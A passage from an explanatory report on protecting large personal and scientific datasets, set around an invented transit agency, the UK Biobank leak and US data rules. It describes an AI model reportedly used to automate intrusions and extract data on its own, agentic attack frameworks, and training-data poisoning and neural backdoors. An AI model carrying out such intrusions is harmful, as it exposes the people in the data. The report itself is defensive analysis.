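The second system is the FBI's National Crime Information Center, which police across the country use to look up warrants, fugitives, missing people and criminal histories. Sources told CNN and the Associated Press that the attack took place on 19 November, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). WPXI's *FBI investigates apparent hack of law enforcement database* (2026) reports that a former FBI official worried more about tampering than theft, because officers act on these records at the roadside. The third case involves the Agriculture Department, and even less is public about it.

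The evidence about Artex itself is firmer. A Chinese engineer released it in July 2026 for organisations to test their own defences, but criminals and spies soon adapted it. It contains no AI model and instead directs outside ones through the stages of a break-in. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) summarises an FBI notice of 13 November, which describes intrusions that went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers using Artex took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* points out that the notice did not tie Artex to the government breaches or name China as responsible.

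In September 2025, hackers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against roughly 30 companies and governments, and up to four of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic blamed Chinese state-backed hackers and estimated that 80 to 90 percent of the work was automated, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*. In one intrusion, the hackers had the model query internal databases and extract the data by itself. Automating this work matters for large datasets because a thief used to need time to find out which of several hundred tables was worth taking.

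The US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains that agentic attack tools change only the speed and scale of attacks. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, all exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before. Working at this speed creates a lot of conspicuous network activity, but Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) notes that this is little help to defenders if an intruder goes from a first foothold to stealing data in minutes, faster than people can respond.

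### Why the thefts succeeded

The intruders at OPM and AT&T logged in with valid passwords, which are plentiful. Infostealers infected 11.1 million machines in 2025 and yielded 3.3 billion stolen passwords, session cookies, cloud tokens and personal records, according to Help Net Security's *Agentic attack chains advance as infostealers flood criminal markets*, which draws on a report by the security company Flashpoint.

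The infected machines amount to about 0.8 percent of the world's 1.4 billion or so Windows computers. Suppose that 500 of the transit agency's staff and contractors can log in to the trip data, and that each has a 0.8 percent chance of an infection in a given year. The chance that at least one of them is infected is

$$1 - 0.992^{500} \approx 98 \text{ percent.}$$

With 20 people, the risk would be 15 percent. The real risk is lower, because office computers are better protected than most and not every infection yields the right password. But it grows quickly with the number of people who have access, and thieves can also recruit insiders. Flashpoint counted 91,321 posts and discussions about recruiting insiders in 2025. Of the posts aimed at insiders in a particular industry, 42 percent were about telecoms.

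Attackers often get in through suppliers. OPM's intruder used a contractor's login, and AT&T's records were on another company's platform. In September 2026, a group called ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's recruitment site and took personal data on thousands of current and former employees. The bureau blamed an unnamed contractor, according to Business Today's *FBI crime database suffers hacking incident in second major intrusion this year*. Another attack involving Artex went through a backup service and reached more than 2,250 of its customers' systems.

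Even companies whose business is data have been caught this way. Mercor, an American firm that hires experts to write training material for AI companies, had data stolen in March 2026. The thieves claimed to have four terabytes and allegedly wanted $1 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, but it is uncertain what the files contained. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese technology report, describes the theft as a supply-chain attack, meaning the attackers came in through something Mercor depended on. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it as of July.

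Owners often learn of a theft from someone else. An outside team alerted OPM to its first intruder, and AT&T found out when a thief boasted. The worst such case required no break-in. Yee recalls a database, apparently holding personal information on up to a billion Chinese citizens, that was open to anyone online for more than a year. It drew wide attention only in 2022, when someone offered the data for sale.

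In each case the thief could take so much because the owner kept so much in one place. Tianjin's clients shared the centre because few of them had reason to run their own supercomputer. AT&T still had call records from 2022 on the platform in 2024. OPM had files on people who had left government long before. The transit agency's two years of trip records are useful to its planners, but a thief who gets in once can take them all. Copying the whole table over an ordinary one-gigabit connection would take a little over three hours.

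### Data brokers

Hackers also sell the data they steal. In August 2026, the FBI traced break-ins across every branch of the US government to a private company in China and accused it of selling the stolen data to Chinese intelligence, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). Beijing denies hacking. But a state that wants predictive data can often buy it legally.

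Data brokers collect or buy information about people they have no dealings with, and sell it. Much of the location data comes from phone apps and the advertising systems built into them. US intelligence is also a customer. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) notes that its open-source systems include data from commercial vendors, some of it revealing.

Justin Sherman led a 2023 Duke University study of how hard it is to buy personal data from brokers. His team bought thousands of records on serving members of the US military, including names, home addresses and details of health and finances, for as little as 12 cents each. The team made some of the purchases through an internet address in Asia. At that price, records on 1,000 people cost $120, a little more than the cost of one AI-written dossier in Paleka and colleagues' study.

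In 2024, the German news site netzpolitik.org and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk obtained 3.6 billion location points from up to 11 million phones in Germany. An American broker gave them the data as a free sample of a subscription. The journalists used it to trace employees of intelligence agencies and military sites from work to their homes. Four points are usually enough to single out one person, and the sample averaged over 300 per phone.

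### The US bulk data rule

A US Justice Department rule (28 CFR Part 202) restricts dealings that would give certain countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. It took effect in April 2025 and carries out President Biden's 2024 executive order. The countries were initially China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also applies to "covered persons", which are companies at least half owned by those countries or their residents, and individuals who live there or work for such companies.

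Selling or licensing bulk data to a covered person is forbidden. Hiring one, buying services from one or taking its investment is allowed, if the American side follows security requirements written by CISA. What counts as bulk depends on the type of data, added up over twelve months of dealings between the same two parties:

| Type of data | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
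| Related biological data, such as proteins or gene activity | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data, including card purchases | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

A file that mixes several types of data is subject to the lowest threshold that applies to any of them. The thresholds apply even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the data, which is sensible given how easily Culnane and colleagues identified people in the Myki records.

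Suppose the invented transit agency is in the United States and a company in Shanghai offers to buy its trip records. Each record shows that a card was at a known stop at a known time, which locates it to well within 1,000 metres. The rule defines a device as anything able to store or transmit data that can be linked to an American, and a smartcard appears to qualify. The limit would then be 1,000 of the agency's 10 million cards, or one rider in 10,000. But the limit applies only to the number of devices, so the agency could sell the full two years of records for 1,000 riders, 1.46 million trips in all, without exceeding it. That 146-megabyte file could do severe harm to the people in it.

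The limit does not apply to data connected with the federal government. The rule covers any amount of location data for places on an official list, and any amount of sensitive data that the seller markets as being about government employees. If a seller offered an American version of Myki's 371 federal police passes under that label, the rule would cover even a single card.

The agency might try to avoid the rule by blurring the stops into zones two kilometres wide. The file would then probably no longer count as precise location data, but it would still be dangerous. The phone study by de Montjoye and colleagues showed that blurring does little to hide people. A licence for the agency's 2-gigabyte model is a harder case. In one of the department's examples, a chatbot can repeat the health records it was trained on, and the department treats licensing the chatbot as selling the records. By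 that reasoning, the agency could not license a model that returns a given rider's usual stops.

If the agency published the trips online, as the state of Victoria did, the rule would probably not apply, because it excludes data that is lawfully available in open repositories. The rule also doesn't stop the agency from selling the whole dataset to an American broker. The agency could also sell it to a Canadian broker under a contract that forbids resale to the listed countries, though such a clause is hard to enforce once the broker has the file. A separate 2024 law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, forbids brokers from selling sensitive data to four of those countries and has no minimum volume, but it applies only to brokers.

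Drug companies and medical researchers raised the opposite objection while the department was drafting the rule. A hospital that sends blood samples from 101 patients to a Chinese laboratory for genome sequencing breaks the rule unless an exemption applies, even if no other laboratory studies the patients' rare disease. The department exempted federally funded research and many clinical trials, and the rule does not cover ordinary academic exchange without a commercial agreement. The department estimates that compliance still costs businesses several hundred million dollars a year. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because nobody outside the buying governments knows how much data they bought before the rule or how much they now steal instead.

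### Selling training data to foreign laboratories

The bulk data rule doesn't cover another trade that worries Washington, because the material sold contains hardly any personal data. American firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, AfterQuery and Turing hire lawyers, doctors, programmers and other experts to produce material for training AI models, which they sell to both American and Chinese labs. Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year on it, according to *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, Forbes Bosnia and Herzegovina's account of a Forbes investigation. The material isn't a predictive dataset, since it predicts nothing about anyone, but it gives buyers a more capable model, which could make a better forecasting system.

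The most valuable product is the reinforcement-learning environment, a practice world in which a model repeatedly tries a task and is rewarded for doing well. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a copy of PowerPoint with a grading guide written by experts. It found at least nine American vendors with Chinese customers. Many environments turn out to be faulty, so Chinese labs reportedly buy the ones that American labs have already tried, which saves computing time on failed experiments. American labs can pay four or five times as much for exclusive rights, but the vendor's staff still remember which mistakes to avoid for the next customer.

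Vendors have good reasons to sell, because another copy of an existing environment costs almost nothing to make and environments lose value as models improve. AfterQuery reportedly earns half of its $100 million in annual revenue from China. Mercor earned about 2 percent of its revenue there in the second quarter of 2026, or at most about $12 million, since its revenue for the whole first half of the year was $614 million. A ban on sales to China would have little effect on Mercor but might ruin AfterQuery.

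*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026), published on the national-security law site Lawfare, argues that the government should stop these sales and already has the legal power to do so. Dagher reasons that chips and training data are both essential to a model, yet Washington has put elaborate export controls on chips while ignoring the data companies. Using existing law would also be quicker than waiting for Congress to pass a new one. Export control is one likely route, since a white paper by the law firm Steptoe (2024) treats controls on training data and model outputs as part of that field. Environments that train a model to design genes or find security holes in software look most like the technology that export controls were written for, and a practice version of PowerPoint would be much harder to cover.

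The advocacy group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy makes a similar case in more alarmed terms. In a report described in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026), the group writes, "What once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased." It points out that Surge AI has worked for the US Air Force and Army and reportedly supplies Tencent, which the Pentagon has labelled a Chinese military company. Tencent disputes the label, which doesn't by itself forbid ordinary commercial sales. The group's main evidence that the trade matters is Kimi K3, a strong model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. But K3 also depended on chips, its developers' skill and perhaps the outputs of American models, so its success doesn't show how much the purchased data contributed.

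Turkel warns in a Hudson Institute paper on export controls that restrictions can weaken the industries they are meant to protect. If dataset exports to China were restricted, vendors would lose income that helps pay for new datasets, and Chinese labs could hire their own experts or buy from vendors in other countries. Officials would also struggle to decide which products to restrict, because the same coding exercise teaches a model both to repair software and to attack it. These problems don't justify leaving everything unregulated. A narrow ban on biology and hacking environments would avoid much of the harm and leave most of the $500 million trade unrestricted.

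According to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, the founders of Mercor's rivals Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised its sales to Chinese customers in December 2026, and Mercor's chief executive rejected the charge that the company was helping those customers copy American models. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win more Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

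## How stored datasets are protected

A transit agency needs its own defences against a thief who uses an analyst's password to steal 14.6 billion trip records, because rules on selling data do not prevent such theft. Several of these defences begin long before anyone tries to log in.

### Grading data and keeping less of it

Grading means sorting data by the harm its loss could do, so that expensive protection goes to the data that needs it. At the agency, the timetable is public, hourly passenger counts for each stop could do a little harm, and trips with card numbers belong in the top grade. A grade works only if software enforces it, and copies tend to lose their grade. If an analyst pulls the trips of 50,000 riders into a spreadsheet, the new file needs the top grade but probably has none. The agency also has to grade the whole table of trips by what somebody could predict from it, because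 any single trip looks harmless.

The agency can also store less data. If it deleted individual trips after 90 days and kept only the hourly counts, the table would shrink from 14.6 billion records to 1.8 billion, or 180 gigabytes. A thief could no longer look up a rider's clinic visits from last year, and riders who had moved away more than 90 days earlier would not appear in the table. But it would still contain 12 or 13 Thursdays, enough to reveal current routines, such as card 4417's trips to the hospital stop most weeks.

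Data holders can also release less detail. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, withholds rare occupations and hospital names from researchers, according to its oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026). It gives home locations only on request, usually as a one-kilometre square, or a ten-kilometre square where few people live. Some projects get a local statistical area instead, but no project gets both, because combining the two maps would make people who live near a boundary easier to identify.

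### Splitting the store

The agency can keep names and payment cards in one system, trips in another, and the list that connects them in a third, each with its own administrators. An intruder who wants a mailing list for a refund scam then has to break into all three. Someone who wants to track a particular person needs only the trips, because that person's public posts can reveal which card is theirs. Culnane and colleagues identified a politician's card this way, using his tweets.

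The agency could go further and give every card a new random number each month. Each monthly table would then hold about 61 trips per rider, and a thief would have to match each rider's April number to their May number. This is easy for regular commuters, because their home and work stops stay the same. The monthly tables also tend not to stay separate, because planners need linked data and eventually someone saves a linked copy.

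UK Biobank gives each project different participant numbers, which can also help trace leaked data. When a screenshot of its data appeared in an online advertisement, its analysts used the numbers to trace the screenshot to one project.

### Encryption and its keys

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For data at rest, meaning stored data, NSA and its partner agencies recommend AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. There are about $10^{77}$ possible keys, too many for anyone to guess the right one, so a stolen disk or lost backup tape is useless without the key. Encryption in transit protects data crossing a network, so someone who taps the line between a card reader and the agency's computers can't read it.

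Encrypting stored data does not protect it from a thief with valid credentials. When an analyst asks for the trips of card 4417, the database checks the analyst's login, fetches the encrypted blocks, has them decrypted, and returns readable rows. It does the same for anyone who logs in with the analyst's password. The intruders in AT&T's Snowflake account could read the call records as easily as AT&T's own staff.

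Good encryption also means the agency has to guard a 32-byte key instead of 1.46 terabytes of data. The usual safeguard is a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never releases it. The master key unlocks lesser keys, perhaps one for each month of trips. If the agency runs the module itself, neither staff at its cloud provider nor an intruder who copies the disks can read the stored tables. But an intruder who takes over a program that is allowed to use the module can have it unlock each month's key in turn without seeing the master key. If the agency loses the master key, it loses the data, so it must also keep and guard a spare.

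### The 2025 attacks on secure processors

A processor normally has to decrypt data before it can count or sort it, and at that moment an administrator or an intruder with control of the machine could read it. Secure enclaves are meant to prevent this by keeping the data encrypted in the computer's memory and decrypting it only inside the processor. The chip can also send a remote customer a signed statement, called an attestation, that a genuine protected machine is running the expected software. The NSA guidance recommends enclaves for processing sensitive data.

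In the autumn of 2025, researchers broke this protection with cheap hardware. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two of the attacks, WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and Birmingham). Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot, and the boards cost between $50 and $1,000. WireTap's board only reads the data passing through it. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attackers built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the original ones, which works when the data can take only a few values.

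These two attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory. The WireTap team then extended its attack to the newer DDR5 as TEE.fail. The team extracted secret keys, including attestation keys, from fully updated Intel and AMD machines and showed how those keys could also defeat the protections on Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Hacker News (2025). The attack takes about three minutes, but the attacker also needs control of the core of the operating system.

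Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist attacks requiring physical access, SecurityWeek reported. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. The chipmakers' position is reasonable for an agency with its own locked machine room. It is much weaker for a customer who rents computers, because the enclave is meant to remove the need to trust the company that owns the building, and that company has physical access and controls the operating system. A stolen attestation key is worse still, since a thief could use it to pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Enclaves are still worth having against an intruder who breaks in remotely.

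### Who may see which rows

Most of the agency's staff don't need records of individual trips. A planner can work from counts, and a refunds clerk needs only the recent trips of one card while that rider has a complaint open. Each person with access has a 0.8 percent yearly risk of an infostealer infection. If only five engineers could read the raw table, the yearly chance of at least one infection among them would be 4 percent, compared with 98 percent for 500 people.

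Role-based restrictions weaken over time as people change jobs and keep their old permissions. If access instead depends on purpose, such as handling a complaint, the software has to check that the complaint exists and concerns the card being unlocked. Otherwise a clerk can unlock any card by typing any complaint number. A stolen password is less of a threat if staff must also plug in a hardware key, which a remote thief doesn't have. The key won't help if the thief has copied the cookie from a session that is already open, or if an employee lends a colleague the account.

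*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) suggests protecting data about dangerous viruses with behavioural biometrics, which recognises users by how they type and move the cursor. This could catch someone using a borrowed account, but the system must first track each user for months, which many employees would dislike.

For the most dangerous actions, such as exporting the whole table or releasing a key, the agency can require a second person's approval. If 20 people have the right to approve, the yearly chance that a thief gets at least one of their accounts is again 15 percent, but the chance of getting at least two is only

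$$1 - 0.992^{20} - 20 \times 0.008 \times 0.992^{19} \approx 1.1 \text{ percent.}$$

That assumes the infections are independent, but one convincing email to the whole team could infect several people at once. Boredom is probably a more common cause of failure, because an approver who sees thirty requests a day, all of them legitimate, stops reading them. Two-person approval also doesn't cover requests too small to require it.

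### Outbound limits

An outbound limit caps how fast data can leave, whoever is asking. Over an ordinary connection of one gigabit a second, the agency's trip table would be gone in

$$\frac{1.46 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes} \times 8}{10^{9} \text{ bits a second}} = 11{,}680 \text{ seconds} \approx 3.2 \text{ hours.}$$

With a cap of one megabyte a second, it would take

$$\frac{1.46 \times 10^{12} \text{ bytes}}{10^{6} \text{ bytes a second}} = 1.46 \text{ million seconds} \approx 17 \text{ days.}$$

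Without the cap, a thief who started at six on a Friday evening would have the whole table before ten that night. With it, the thief would have about 15 percent by eight on Monday morning, when somebody might notice. The cap would hardly affect normal work. A day's new trips come to 2 gigabytes, so the nightly backup would take 33 minutes. Restoring the full table to another site after a fire would take 17 days, so the agency would need another method, such as carrying disks.

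A thief could need far less than 17 days by shrinking the records before copying them out. A card number between one and 10 million fits in 24 bits, one of 8,000 stops in 13, and any second in two years in 26. Each trip then takes 63 bits, or about 8 bytes, instead of 100 bytes, and copying the card numbers, stops and times of all 14.6 billion trips would take about 32 hours. The agency could slow this down by preventing users from running their own programs where the data is stored, or by setting a much lower cap.

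A cap on volume does almost nothing against a thief who wants specific records. One rider's two-year history is 146 kilobytes, so the histories of 1,000 chosen people could be copied in under two and a half minutes. The agency's 2-gigabyte model would take 33 minutes. A daily limit on how many riders' individual trips an account can open makes more sense against targeted theft. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend this kind of limit on how much data a user can get in a given time, wherever research doesn't require bulk downloads.

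The total flow of data out of the system needs a limit, as well as the flow from each account, because the small streams that the alleged Tianjin thief described could each have stayed under a per-account limit. Slowing a thief down helps only if someone is watching, and the second intruder at OPM went undetected for eleven months.

### Logs, alarms and decoys

A log records who opened which data and when. The agency needs this record to tell which riders to warn after a theft, although it does not directly prevent one. An intruder with administrator rights will try to edit the log, so the agency should store it on a separate system and sign it cryptographically so that changes can be detected. The log also needs to be kept confidential, because a list of the cards that police have looked up reveals whom they are investigating.

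Software can search the log for odd behaviour, such as a login from an unexpected country or a surge of downloads in the week before an employee leaves, but it also raises false alarms. If 500 people use the data on 250 days a year and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of those user-days, it will raise 1,250 false alarms a year, or five every working day, and catch perhaps one real theft. With 20 users it would raise only 50, few enough for someone to look into each one. Limiting access to fewer people therefore makes monitoring more effective, as well as reducing the number of passwords to steal.

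Decoy records cause fewer false alarms. The agency could hide 1,000 invented riders among the 10 million. They would make up 0.01 percent of the passenger counts, too little to mislead a planner, and nobody would have a legitimate reason to open their histories. A thief copying riders' records in random order would reach a decoy after about 10,000 riders on average, which would take 24 minutes at one megabyte a second. After two hours, the thief would have copied 50,000 riders, half a percent of the table, and the chance of having reached at least one decoy would be over 99 percent.

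Invented riders used as decoys have to look real, with jobs, holidays and occasional missed trains, or the thief will filter them out. Insiders may know which cards are fake, and someone who wants only an ex-partner's card will never open a decoy record. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that in science, a fake record realistic enough to fool a thief might also end up in a legitimate study.

### Deletion

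Deleting a file usually removes only the computer's record of where it is stored. The NSA guidance lists safer methods, including overwriting the disk and cryptographic erasure, which destroys the key to encrypted data. Cryptographic erasure suits the agency well. If each month of trips has its own key, destroying the key for March 2024 also makes every encrypted backup of that month unreadable, including forgotten tapes.

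The protection of stored datasets does not cover copies that have left the agency in readable form. Until 2024, UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own computers on condition that they deleted it when their projects ended. About 700 institutions whose agreements have expired have not confirmed the deletion. In April 2026, some 1,200 projects still legitimately held downloads. The contract lets UK Biobank audit deletions, but an auditor can't prove that nobody kept a copy on a memory stick. Some researchers have lost access for failing to remove participants' data from their private code repositories, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*.

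### Trusted research environments

A trusted research environment combines most of these defences and restricts what analysts can take out. Approved analysts send their code to run on the data, or log in to a closed workspace where they can use it. They can't export records, and someone checks each result before release to make sure it doesn't reveal individuals. OpenSAFELY, which gives researchers access to English health records in this way, keeps a public log of every job run on the real data.

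These environments usually follow the Five Safes, a set of principles from the UK's Office for National Statistics. These principles require vetted people, approved projects, data stripped of identifying details, a secure setting and checked outputs. The British health department's guidance on who may use genetic data and how, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (DHSC, 2026), also draws on the Five Safes.

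Hiding small numbers in an output may not protect the people they describe, because readers can sometimes work them out from the totals. Suppose an analyst wants to export a table of passengers leaving the hospital stop in three late-night hours, and the numbers are 60, 42 and 1. A checker would hide the 1, because somebody who saw the rider there would know whose trip it was. But if the table still gave the total as 103, anyone could find the 1 by subtraction. To prevent this, UK Biobank tells researchers to round small numbers to at least the nearest five and to calculate totals from the rounded figures, so the table would read 60, 40, 0 and 100. The NSA guidance recommends adding noise through differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one record can change a published answer, and warns that this reduces accuracy somewhat.

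A trusted research environment could also let outside researchers use the transit agency's trip records without the agency publishing them, as Victoria mistakenly did with its own. But it needs staff to check results and enough computing power for everyone's work. Bloomfield and colleagues, who favour such environments, say that training large AI models inside one might require special computing clusters or a partnership with a big cloud company.

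### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank began giving researchers access in 2012. It says it followed the Five Safes, although at first a safe setting meant a contract requiring the researcher's institution to keep the data secure, and safe outputs meant that UK Biobank reviewed publications. In 2021 it opened an online platform, and from mid-2024 nearly all new work had to be done there. The platform marked UK Biobank's own files as non-downloadable, but researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether the results contained participants' records. medConfidential, a campaign group for medical privacy, pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* in March 2026 that the platform seemed to have no output checking.

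On 14 April, an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that UK Biobank data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most were harmless, such as offers of help with analysis, but three offered data on individual participants. Murray told Parliament that at least one of the three appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (*Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, 2026). The data had no names or addresses.

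UK Biobank traced the listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. In one case a postgraduate student had used a registered colleague's login, and in another a temporary employee had used a registered researcher's account. The origin of the remaining dataset is still unclear. The oversight committee believes that everyone involved altered the participants' tables and then exported them. The altered copies lost the "no download" label attached to the original files, and the platform's rules allowed an altered table to pass as a research result.

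The committee believes that no data was sold through the listings, but admits that it relied heavily on what the institutions told it. UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one seller, and an investigator at one of the hospitals examined a dataset after contacting another seller. So at least some of the sellers had data to supply, and it is hard to be sure that nobody else received any.

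UK Biobank's monitoring had not flagged the listings. The company that runs the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that researchers had already put participants' data on public websites by mistake dozens of times, and that one file held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people.

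UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April, cutting off more than 20,000 researchers and stopping analyses midway. Some complained of missed thesis deadlines. The delay was long because checking every output by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and an automated system won't be ready until 2027. Under the plan in UK Biobank's *UKB-RAP*, researchers would return in stages, at first without downloads and then with a small team checking results by hand. A users' meeting on 16 December is about the staged reopening, according to the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026).

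Output checks would stop anyone from simply downloading an altered table, which would have prevented the thefts as the committee describes them. But the committee's claim that an incident like this "should no longer be possible" once the checks are in place is too confident, because an insider could still hide records in what looks like a file of statistics, or photograph the screen. Two-factor login, now mandatory, stops people who know only a colleague's password, but not people whose colleague reads out the code. These methods are slower, though, and stealing 500,000 people's records with a phone camera would take a very long time.

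Critics thought the gap was inexcusable. BMJ Group's *Trust without safeguards* argues that UK Biobank was an outlier, because well-run services have long separated access to data from the release of results, since researchers are not experts in what a table might disclose. UK Biobank replies that no comparable service has so many users, and that it knows of no participant who has been identified without their own help. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that treating every researcher as a risk would "throttle the science". The half-year closure also held back research, and earlier output checks would probably have disrupted it less.

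### What official guidance covers

The 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain gives ten recommendations that could serve as a starting checklist. Several are meant to keep data secret, including grading data by sensitivity, encryption, secure storage and deletion. Others are meant to keep data unaltered, such as tracking where it came from and having whoever changes a dataset digitally sign the new version. The list omits limits on outbound transfers, two-person approval and decoys, which are the measures most useful against a thief who has already logged in. For other controls, the guidance refers to NIST SP 800-53, a much longer catalogue of general security controls.

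Sherman examined how well such general standards cover AI. He classified seven kinds of AI-related data, from training data to model weights, by criteria including who might attack the data and whether it is stored, moving or in use. He concluded that existing standards on access control, monitoring and encryption already cover many of the risks, so organisations don't need to invent new defences for them.

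Sherman found two clear exceptions. One is poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered so that the model learns something false. The other is a neural backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Encryption and passwords don't help when bad records arrive through the proper channel. If a contractor's faulty or rigged card readers sent the transit agency a million fake trips, the agency would encrypt them, back them up and train on them. Sherman recommends filtering training data, testing the finished model and checking suppliers. He left AI agents out of his analysis because their ability to act semi-independently complicates matters. An agent that holds a planner's login is another account for an agency to restrict and monitor.

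### Grading scientific data by what a model could learn

Trusted research environments are expensive, so someone has to decide which data needs one. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a system for data about pathogens, which could help an AI model design a more dangerous virus. Their five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) grade data by what a model trained on it could learn to do:

| Level | Examples of data | Who gets access | Main protections |
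|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Most biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Users under managed access | Logs, anomaly detection, download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Also hardware keys and watermarks |
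| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Users whose particular use has approval | Also a trusted research environment, secure enclaves and decoys |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known strains | Users who pass screening in advance | Also facial recognition and monitoring across institutions |

The restricted levels would cover only about 1 percent of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal them. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the general idea of controlling such data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*,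 also argues for such controls.

There is some evidence that a model's abilities depend on its training data. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the model did badly at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. Researchers who also helped write the proposal then trained it further on human viruses, and it got better at this and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out therefore does not protect anyone if others can easily add it back. That supports controlling the data itself, since Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that nobody can recall data once it is online. But the proposal applies only to new data, so virus genomes that are already public would stay public.

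*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a friendly critique from the University of Virginia, examines the hardest case for these controls. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and within days Moderna had settled the design of its vaccine. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. If that exemption had depended on the World Health Organization's emergency declaration, it would not have taken effect until 30 January. The genome would probably have been BDL-1, which requires little more than user registration and logs, so the delay in sharing it might have been short. But results from experiments on how the virus spreads and evades immunity would have been BDL-3, and many laboratories needed them quickly, so the exemption would need a trigger that works within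 days.

The proposal also acknowledges that its grades rest on the assumption that experimental results, such as how tightly a virus binds to human cells, are more dangerous than raw genomes. Some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genomes alone, and if that approach keeps improving, BDL-1 data would need much stronger protection. The proposal criticises older US rules as vague for asking scientists what they "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, but uses the same phrase to define BDL-1 to BDL-4. It expects the board to replace the phrase with specific lists of viruses, data types and quantities. BDL-3 also calls for secure enclaves. The proposal concedes that hiding data throughout a research project may be impossible, but it doesn't discuss attacks on enclaves such as TEE.fail.

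## How private data leaks through statistics and trained models

Even if the invented transit agency secures its trip records, it will still publish passenger counts based on them, and it may let people query a model trained on them. Either the counts or the model can reveal individual records without a break-in. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that privacy is hard to ensure in published statistics even when an organisation fully controls access to the data.

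Suppose that the agency answers any request for a count, as long as the answer is at least 50. Someone wants to know whether a former partner went to the clinic last Thursday. The partner has a student pass and is the only student-pass holder whose home stop is Elm Street. The person first asks how many riders got off at the clinic's stop on Thursday, and the agency answers 212. The person then asks for the same count without student-pass holders from Elm Street, and the agency answers 211. Each answer covers more than 200 people and looks harmless, but subtracting one from the other, which is called a differencing attack, shows that the partner got off at that stop.

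The minimum of 50 doesn't help, because neither count is small. Rounding to the nearest five helps only sometimes. It turns both 212 and 211 into 210, but it turns 213 and 212 into 215 and 210. Since leaving out one rider can lower the count by at most one, that gap of five also gives the visit away. About one pair in five falls on either side of a rounding boundary like this, and the attacker can keep trying with slightly different hours or an extra stop. If the final digits vary at random, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

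$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89 \text{ percent.}$$

### Why too many accurate answers give everything away

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this problem is general. Suppose a table holds one secret value for each of $n$ riders, 1 if the rider visited the clinic and 0 if not. An attacker can name any group of riders and learn how many of them went, with an error of at most $E$ in each answer.

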